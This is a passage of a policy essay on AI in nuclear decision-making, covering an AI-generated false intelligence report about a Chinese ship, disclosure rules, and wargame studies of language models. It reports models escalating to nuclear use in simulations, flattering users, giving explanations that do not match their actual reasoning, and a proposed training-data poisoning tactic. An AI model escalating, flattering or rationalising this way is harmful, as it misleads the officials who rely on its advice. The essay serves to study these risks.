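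He starts from the fact that a nuclear decision depends on a general picture of what the adversary is doing. Conventional sensors, weapons and intelligence networks supply much of that picture, and AI is spreading through all of them. Even if a government kept AI out of NC3 entirely, the president's view of a crisis could therefore come partly from AI without the president knowing. Errors could also build up as one model's output becomes another's input. Adversaries could introduce more errors, for example with a fake video of a leader's speech or disinformation designed to distort the signs that warning analysts look for.

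It is hard to dispute that such routes exist, but how much they matter is much less certain. Shanahan's article describes no actual case of an AI error reaching a nuclear decision this way, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from what happened before AI. He also says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so nobody can quantify the risk.

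### How a doubtful finding becomes a firm one

An error could gain authority as it is passed up to officials. In an invented example, a classifier examines a satellite image of a missile base and marks three vehicles as possible mobile launchers, each with a score of 60 per cent.

| Who handles it | What the text now states | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Three vehicles, each possibly a launcher, 60 per cent | |
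| A language model summarising the day's images | "Three probable launchers left the base" | The scores have gone, and "possibly" has become "probable" |
| An analyst who uses AI to put the summary into a standard report | "Three launchers left the base" | The text now has a reference number and the name of a military unit |
| A staff officer condensing 20 reports into a page | "The adversary is dispersing its missiles" | A movement has become a plan |
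| An adviser on the call with the president | "We've seen them disperse" | The source has gone |

If the three scores are accurate and independent, the chance that all three vehicles are launchers is only about 22 per cent. Nobody lied, and people mostly did their jobs, which require them to shorten long texts. Caveats are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. Even if each of the four handovers preserved the caveat nine times in ten, it would reach the president only about two times in three.

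Writing a proper intelligence report used to take time and some knowledge of the rules, so the standard format was modest evidence that somebody had taken care. A language model can now produce the same format in seconds from a guess, so the format can mislead officials about how much care went into a report.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

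Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

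The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The United States then called off the operation, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times.

All of this comes from sources CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints some of CNN's paragraphs, in which four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Ynet's summary attributes both details to all four sources, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it was. Apparently,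 no chatbot was involved in that error.

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP's. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" depends on one of the sources. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

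The operation was a conventional boarding, and no published account suggests that anyone considered using nuclear weapons. The same source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. Leaders on both sides would have had to make several more bad decisions before either side considered using nuclear weapons.

Still, the case supports an important part of Shanahan's argument, because officers acted on intelligence that AI had shaped and apparently did not know it. It does not show how often such errors reach a nuclear decision. But Kehler says a president would most likely consider nuclear use during a confrontation that had already escalated, and mistakenly boarding a Chinese ship could start such a confrontation.

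People stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence, so supporters of human oversight can fairly count this as a success, though a late one. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error came to light, so officials might have found it through a routine check or one officer's hunch. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's finding that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The officials also had time to look again before anyone boarded, whereas a president with ten minutes could not send a report back for review.

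Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has published what other evidence the analyst had or how reliable the chatbot had been before. The term is a poor description of the officers who prepared the boarding, because they could not have been deferring to a machine if they didn't know one was involved. They trusted an analyst and a familiar kind of document, as the military trains them to do.

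### Bad intelligence before AI

Intelligence agencies made similar mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had been unable to question directly.

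Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She said bad officers leave out the uncertainty in their data and never ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

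The older failures show that removing AI would not ensure that officials know where their evidence came from, but AI can still increase the risk. An officer who doubts a colleague's report can call and ask how the colleague knows. If the colleague copied a chatbot's answer, they may be unable to explain where it came from unless the software kept a list of the documents it used. AI also lets one analyst produce many more reports without giving anyone more time to check them.

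Intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards in response to earlier failures. The Belfer Center (2024) traces these standards to a law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which required an official to ensure that finished intelligence is objective and draws on all available sources. The standards work best when analysts know what their conclusions depend on, but analysts who use a chatbot may not know this.

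On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data, probably in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI command-and-control system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators identified two main failures: the military had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and its computer systems did not exchange information.

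American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day with Maven's help. Staffs were losing notes long before AI, but a staff that approves so many targets has little time to look for a stray note about any one of them. Provenance could have prevented the strike only if the target record had included later corrections as well as the original source. Palantir has since changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

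### Several reports with one cause of error

An official who doubts a report will naturally look for another that agrees with it. Suppose three commands each gave the ship's manifest to the same language model and then reported nuclear components. The official would see what looked like three independent reports. But if the model mistook an ordinary industrial pump for part of a uranium enrichment plant, it would probably do so for all three commands. The second and third reports would then add little evidence, just as a radar adds little if it repeats the satellites' false alarms.

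Asking one model the same question several times can catch random errors, which may not recur, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. A model from another company is a better check, but the two may have learned from much of the same public text. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes how an adversary might exploit this overlap by publishing millions of web pages containing the line "never attack country X" for developers to collect as training data. A forged manifest would fool even models with nothing in common, as well as human analysts who had no other evidence.

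A report can appear to confirm itself, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. The chatbot in the ship case drew on government databases. If someone had stored the false report in one of them, another analyst's chatbot could have retrieved it and presented it as existing intelligence about the ship. There is no public evidence that this happened, but software that searches old reports to write new ones makes circular reporting easier.

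News coverage of the ship has the same weakness. Ynet, AFP, Slashdot and gCaptain (the shipping site that published Schuler's article) all repeated CNN's story, so the five reports come from one investigation.

An official can judge whether a second report independently confirms the first by asking what would have made them differ. A second chatbot answer based on the same cargo manifest would probably differ only if the first contained a random error. A photograph of the cargo being loaded or an informant at the port might also be wrong, but not because a model misread the manifest.

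AI could also help with this problem. If every report included a record of its sources and the AI models used to produce it, software could warn busy staff that twelve alarming reports all came from one intercepted message.

### The people between developers and users

Müller and colleagues give the job of making sure such records exist to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into the existing organisation and procedures of a military or government. Integrators may be project managers, systems engineers, lawyers, security specialists or experts on how people use machines. They have to understand both the system's developers and its users well enough to explain each group to the other. Developers may know little about war, and users, who include politicians, commanders and intelligence advisers, may know little about AI.

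They get little attention because nobody notices them when they do their job well. Müller and colleagues illustrate what happens without them with a case from 2025, when senior American officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. A journalist was in the chat because one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but the officials had used an app made for the public to plan for war, and nobody was there to spot the danger.

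An off-the-shelf language model could enter government in much the same way, since anyone can open one in a browser. If a government wanted to use such a model in decisions about going to war, Müller and colleagues would have integrators tell users:

- which situations the model cannot handle, with nuclear escalation as one example
- that it may give a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know
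- what the government has changed, including any extra training or safeguards
- when the developer updates the underlying model, since an update can break an arrangement that worked the day before.

Integrators would also log all of the model's inputs and outputs. They would check whether the model's explanation of an answer matches the reasoning it actually used, because researchers have found cases where the two differ. They would also build a separate system to compare the model's output with established military, political and legal doctrine.

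The leading developers publish long reports on what their models can do and how they fail, so Müller and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that off-the-shelf models come with "practically no documentation". But an officer could not learn from these reports how often a model misidentifies a ship's cargo. An integrator could measure this by testing the model on several hundred manifests from ships that inspectors had already searched.

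This kind of test also limits their argument that advice on whether to go to war is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The argument holds for a recommendation to strike first, but a claim about what is in a ship's hold, or whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, can be proved wrong. Integrators could measure error rates for much of the factual work that feeds into a nuclear decision, even if they could never do so for the final judgement.

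Staff need time to investigate a model's weaknesses, record them and train users, and they may not get much. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Defense Department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days is implausibly short for all that work, but the official's account might mean only that staff added a new version to a platform they had already tested.

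They would also need to be able to say no to powerful people. Users often outrank integrators and can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. A user who finds the official system too restrictive may go back to the public version, as Müller and colleagues warn. That would be the worst result for provenance, because the government would have no log at all. (Whether integrators should answer for the harm when they fail is a separate question.)

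### Requiring officials to disclose the use of AI

Shanahan proposes that American national security leaders should, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that help develop nuclear options. Generative AI systems, which include large language models, produce new text, images or other content.

The United States already has part of such a rule for intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has long required analysts to identify their sources in finished reports, under its directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. In December 2024 it updated a companion standard on public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, the update introduced the first citation requirements for AI, including generative AI.

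These rules leave gaps. The companion standard covers public and commercial information, but the chatbot in the ship case also used classified intercepts. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* explains that the general directive applies only to products each agency designates. No published account makes clear whether the ship report fell under either rule or whether the analyst broke one.

In that case, if one line had disclosed that a chatbot identified the cargo, officers would have known at the start what they learned only when the operation was about to begin. Disclosure would also help a senior analyst notice that three reports had used the same model, and help investigators trace an error afterwards.

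Shanahan's wording, however, would probably not have covered the ship report, because the report supported a boarding rather than a nuclear option. It also leaves out classifiers and forecasting models, although a classifier produced the doubtful finding in the missile-base example. This limit is odd because he warns in the same passage that AI outputs made for other purposes can enter nuclear planning without attribution. He ends the article by demanding more broadly that national leaders understand what role, if any, AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. That demand would cover these cases, but it would be much harder to carry out.

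If the rule covered everything, the label might soon be on almost every page. Suppose a command produces 1,000 reports, of which 20 contain a serious error. AI helped with 900 of the reports, including 19 of the bad ones. A labelled report would then have a 2.1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, compared with 2 per cent for reports in general, so officers would be right to stop paying attention to the label.

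The label would be more useful if it stated what the AI did. "AI used" could mean that software corrected the spelling, translated an intercept or identified what was in the hold. An officer would learn more from "A language model identified the cargo, and nobody has checked the original documents." That is short enough for a briefing, but a staff officer or another language model could cut it from the next summary, as happened to the 60 per cent scores. Agencies would have to attach the disclosure to the claim and forbid anyone to pass on the claim without it.

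Even a precise label of AI's role does not show whether a claim is true. Some officials might reject a correct warning because AI had contributed to it. Analysts who expect that reaction would have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a disclosure rule that depends on their honesty would then miss the cases that matter most. Disclosure gives somebody a reason to check the claim, but that person still needs the original evidence, the skill to interpret it and enough time.

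Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He therefore wants military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies now of where AI could influence nuclear decisions, covering the most likely and the most dangerous routes, and to share the results with senior civilian and military leaders. Advisers who had read such a study would know before an emergency call began which parts of the briefing were likely to depend on AI.

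## AI that recommends what to do

Advice to board a ship differs from a report of what the ship carries, because an official could accept every fact in the report and still think boarding unwise. A decision-support system can produce both, often in the same paragraph.

### Assessments and recommendations

An assessment, such as "an attack is likely", describes what is happening or how likely something is, while a recommendation, such as "raise the alert level", is about what to do. Moving from an assessment to a recommendation requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be, as does deciding whether to launch on a warning.

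Suppose two advisers agree that the chance of an attack is 20 per cent. One thinks that failing to raise the alert before a real attack would be ten times as bad as raising it needlessly, so she would raise it whenever the chance exceeded about 9 per cent. The other thinks it would be only twice as bad, because he fears the adversary would mistake a higher alert for preparations to strike, so he would wait until the chance exceeded about 33 per cent. She therefore advises raising the alert and he advises against it, and the president can ask each of them why.

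A software recommendation to raise the alert depends on a ratio of how much worse one disaster would be than another, even if nobody entered one. The ratio may come from the text on which developers trained the model, from later training on people's preferences, or from a staff officer's instructions. Engineers can test forecasts by counting how often events given a 20 per cent chance happen, but they cannot test whether the ratio is right, because no record of past events shows how much worse one disaster is than another. A leader who follows the recommendation therefore adopts somebody's priorities along with the estimate, and may not know whose priorities they are.

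### How advice steers a leader who can refuse it

Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that decision-support systems influence how people frame a problem, which options they see and what they choose. This can happen even when a leader keeps full power to refuse the system's recommendations.

An AI's recommendation can set the starting point for a discussion. In October 1962 Kennedy and many of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade only after days of argument. If a computer had put "air strike" at the top of the first morning's briefing, they would have been just as free to reject it, but anyone who preferred a blockade would have had to explain why the group should depart from the recommendation. People usually adjust too little from the first answer they hear, which psychologists call anchoring.

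The list of options can steer just as strongly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put nuclear policy questions to eight language models. Their arms control questions offered only two answers, to cooperate or not. When they repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" added, the models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Someone who saw only the original results would not have known that the models would propose this.

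A language model's answers may also match what users want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. A president who asks whether a limited strike is the only credible response may get an answer more favourable to a strike than one who asks for the case against it.

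Jensen and colleagues tested something close to this by adding sentences that described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. So if a frightened official described a crisis in these terms, some models would be more likely to recommend nuclear use.

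Finally, a model can give fluent reasons that had little to do with how it reached the recommendation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tried to guard against this in simulated nuclear crises by making each model write its analysis before it chose an action. He found some signs that the analysis mattered. Claude, for example, argued for stopping short of full-scale nuclear war and always did. But in some games GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately and then held back anyway, so writing the reasons first does not prove that they produced the choice.

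*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently reproducing the historical record, so any strategic argument it gave for the invasion would have been irrelevant.

A model, like a human adviser, may give a reason for its recommendation that is not the real one. Refuting that reason may not change the advice, and an official could waste scarce minutes arguing against it. Staff can check by changing the fact that the model cites and asking again. If the recommendation stays the same, that fact was probably not the reason for it.

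### Advisers who consult the same system

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in 1972, using the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as a leading example.

Suppose six advisers each ask the same model what to do before they join the president's call, and four of them arrive with the same proposal and nearly the same arguments. The president hears four experienced people agree, but their opinions may all come from the model and could share its mistakes. The other two advisers may wonder what they have missed, and to object they must argue against both their colleagues and a system that seems to have read far more than they have.

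Early language models were bad at simulating disagreement. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had two OpenAI models write discussions among simulated national security advisers. The advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. The researchers called this a "farcical harmony", but expected more capable models to do better. If they are right, a newer model might be useful as an assigned dissenter.

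Consulting several AI systems may not solve the problem, because people can feel pressure to conform when the systems agree, much as they do when colleagues agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, treats this pressure as a drawback to weigh against any gain in accuracy.

Advisers who ask the same model the same question might get different answers. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the options each time. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

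This inconsistency makes false agreement less likely but creates another danger, because an official who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, five attempts will produce at least one such recommendation 67 per cent of the time. Unless the software keeps a log, nobody else at the meeting will know about the other four answers.

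### Threats and use in Payne's simulated crises

Payne's study, published in February 2026, attracted more press attention than most research on AI and nuclear weapons. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

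In each turn, each side chose an action without seeing the other's. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Once a model reached the nuclear options, the simulation sometimes raised its choice at random by one to three steps to imitate accidents.

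Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the same figure for nuclear signalling in its headline and for nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Both figures are in Payne's paper and come from separate counts. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", in 95 per cent of games (20 of the 21). At least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent of games.

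The second count probably overstates how often models chose to use nuclear weapons. It covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of those actions are only threats, a "strategic nuclear threat" and a "final nuclear warning". It also seems to include accidents, as Payne's figures for full-scale nuclear war certainly do. Of the three full-scale wars he recorded, Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened because the simulation escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Even so, deliberate use of smaller nuclear weapons was clearly common.

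| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the "tactical use" level, share of games | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached full-scale nuclear war, including accidents | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is the most relevant finding for nuclear decisions. The model reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the two sets of games used different scenarios. Even so, a test without time pressure could make a model look safer than it would be in an emergency.

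No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules may explain much of it. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation".

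### What causes the escalation

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got quite different results from their own game, in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, and the demonstrations stopped. But when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

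One suggestion is that escalation may come more from the game's objectives than from the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the models' training text. Books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat.

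League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose theirs from a menu, so the menu could be the cause. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately.

Payne's scoring supports their suspicion about the rules, but the rules cannot be the whole explanation, because escalation evidently also depended on which models were playing. In one of his scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated within 16 turns to threatening each other's cities.

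The explanation based on goals isn't very reassuring when the AI is an adviser. Military staffs normally plan towards an objective they have been given, so a model that turns to nuclear weapons when told to win would receive that kind of instruction in ordinary use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues tested five models in a wargame, and all five showed some escalation. Elbaum and Panter, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), think the problem is manageable. They adapted the wargame and used a small model with little safety training. Their prompt was about 1,800 words long, and adding an instruction to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making the output less random cut the score by 48 per cent.

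They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. They tested only one model, with ten runs of each version, and did not measure whether the calmer players achieved their aims, so they cannot show that the advice got better. If adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt can halve escalation, other words could presumably raise it, and whoever writes the prompt has a large and mostly invisible influence on the advice.

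### Models asked to recommend

In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 107 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia played in 21 teams as advisers to the president. They recommended how to respond to a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and then what to do after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately.

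GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4, the more capable model, matched them on only 8. It made little difference whether the instructions described the simulated advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". By the study's own measure, the models were less aggressive when they answered directly than when they first wrote out a discussion, but they were also less like the experts, so the models did not differ from the humans simply by being more warlike.

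A recommendation reflects a view of what matters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 applied the same written priorities differently. The briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. Adding this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels. It made GPT-4 less likely to recommend holding fire, but no more likely to recommend shooting.

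Jensen and colleagues provide a larger and more recent test. They wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and asked each model to recommend one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these responses recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a model that answers consistently may not be cautious.

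The models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some openly threaten early nuclear use. They did not put the questions to human experts, so nobody can say whether 8 or 23 per cent is too high. The five options did not include asking for more information, which in many crises would be the best advice.

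Two other tests suggest that such answers can be fragile. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a deliberately amoral prompt and found that three Claude models launched nuclear weapons 52 times when the prompt was in English but only 5 times, in 180 runs, when it was in Japanese. Five other models launched almost every time in every language. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested newer models in November. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. The numbers are small, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same sensitivity to nationality in the scenario where he compared them.

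### Playing a leader and advising one

Panda and Reddie say that treating games between AI models as wargames is a "category error". Such games yield data only about models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and people would still be the ones fighting a nuclear war.

This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents behave. It is a weaker objection to using them to predict what a model would advise, since that does depend on the model. But Payne's models had a different role from an adviser's. They had to win rather than inform anyone, and half of them played a leader whose profile described him as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. A model with a different role and instructions might well behave differently.

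GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a state | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games* |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for at most 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games* |
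| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Decide on a launch under an amoral prompt | Almost always |

*\*Includes some threats and possibly accidents.*

Part of the gap comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in another. Payne's games without a deadline lasted about 22 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 35 per cent of such games, which is more than GPT-5.2 did. His deadline games lasted about 11 turns, so the same assumption gives only 20 per cent, far below the 100 per cent he found. GPT-5.2 was therefore not obviously more willing to use nuclear weapons as a leader than as an adviser, except when it was running out of time. (It played only a handful of games of each kind.)

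Payne responds to doubts about relevance by saying that nobody is handing a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", as he told Axios, but that such models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. League and Dawson expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI. They would study both a model's advice and how far the rest of the team follows it.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is stricter, concluding that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. One of the dangers he lists is "decision laundering", which presumably means running a choice through a simulation to make it look like the result of analysis. He would use these games mainly to expose failures in AI systems that influence decisions, and he and Payne nearly agree on that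 narrower purpose.

### People who decide with AI advice

None of these studies had a person receive a model's advice and then decide. The closest is Tao's experiment with 113 people, in which a mistaken AI warning persuaded many participants to launch. However, the AI in that study both estimated the chance of attack and recommended a strike, so the results cannot separate the effect of the estimate from that of the recommendation.

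Some evidence from outside nuclear crises suggests that advice can have little effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

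That is evidence against the idea that a fluent model can persuade anyone to do anything. But people know roughly how generous they want to be, and no adviser has better information about that. A president facing an unfamiliar warning has far less knowledge to rely on, and the adviser may have evidence that the president hasn't seen.

Rautenbach wants governments to fund experimental wargames in which many groups play the same crisis and only the AI support varies. To measure directly how a recommendation steers people, researchers could give one group an estimate alone, another the same estimate with a recommendation, and a third the estimate with an unranked list of options. If the second group acted differently from the first, the recommendation would be the cause, since both would have the same facts.

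### The CSIS wargames of 2023

Writers on AI and escalation sometimes cite wargames that tested how knowing about a rival's AI capabilities affects crisis decisions. In these games, described in the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers without AI advice. One group received intelligence about how far the rival had adopted AI, and the other did not. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did.

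In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices, and over 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. In discussion, the players who lacked the intelligence put more effort into diplomacy, which they hoped would reduce their uncertainty about the rival's AI. The players who had the intelligence worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misclassify extra surveillance as escalation.

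The experiment was too small to support CSIS's view that the result is evidence against AI being inherently escalatory. If half of one group and a fifth of the other had favoured a military response, a test on groups of about 15 would more likely than not have missed the difference. The experiment also compared players who knew about a rival's AI with players who did not, so it could not show how they would have behaved against a rival without AI.

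## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

A president who ordered a strike on a computer's recommendation could later truthfully say that the decision was his and that he had no way of knowing the advice was wrong. Whether his ignorance excuses him depends partly on what people want him to answer for.

### Authority, responsibility, liability and accountability

Authority is the right to make a decision that others must carry out. A person who is morally responsible for a decision deserves praise or blame for it. Legal liability exposes a person or state to punishment or an order to pay compensation. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

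The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that authority, accountability, legal liability and blame can be separate matters. The captain of the USS Vincennes had the authority to fire. Navy investigators made him and his officers explain their actions, so there was some accountability, though mainly to their own service. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Neither the investigation nor the payment settled how much blame the captain deserved, and people still argue about it.

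In American nuclear decisions, the president and the head of Strategic Command stand in quite different positions:

| | President | Head of Strategic Command |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can order nuclear use alone | Advises, and carries out lawful orders |
| Moral responsibility | For the order, and for how carefully he weighed the advice | For the advice, and for carrying out the order |
| Legal liability | Broad immunity from American criminal prosecution for official acts, under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling | Subject to military law |
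| Accountability | To Congress, which can impeach him, and to voters | To the president, the defense secretary and congressional committees |

### When an official's own reasons run out

Cotton promised the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Accountability is harder to protect than authority. A government can protect the president's authority with codes and procedures that only he can use. Accountability also requires an official who can give reasons for a decision, and no procedure guarantees that he will have reasons of his own.

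Before the Senate confirmed him, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described what such reasons might be in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He wrote that a recommendation on using strategic forces would probably depend on the president's objectives, the state of the forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effect on the vital interests of the United States and its allies, and that it would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict.

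The president sets the objectives and staff can report the state of the forces, but someone has to forecast the consequences, and software might take over that task. Suppose a model estimates an 80 per cent chance that an adversary will back down after a limited strike, and a 30 per cent chance if the United States waits. The commander recommends the strike and, when the president asks why, cites the two figures. If the president then asks why the adversary would back down, the commander can say only that the model did well in tests. The commander's formal role has not changed, but he is now relaying a recommendation instead of making one. The president, who would have to justify the strike to Congress, would be even less able to explain it.

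A rough test of whether someone can answer for a decision made with AI advice is how many times they can answer "why?" before the only reason left is the system's output. Human analysts also run out of reasons for their forecasts eventually, but they can join the discussion and take questions.

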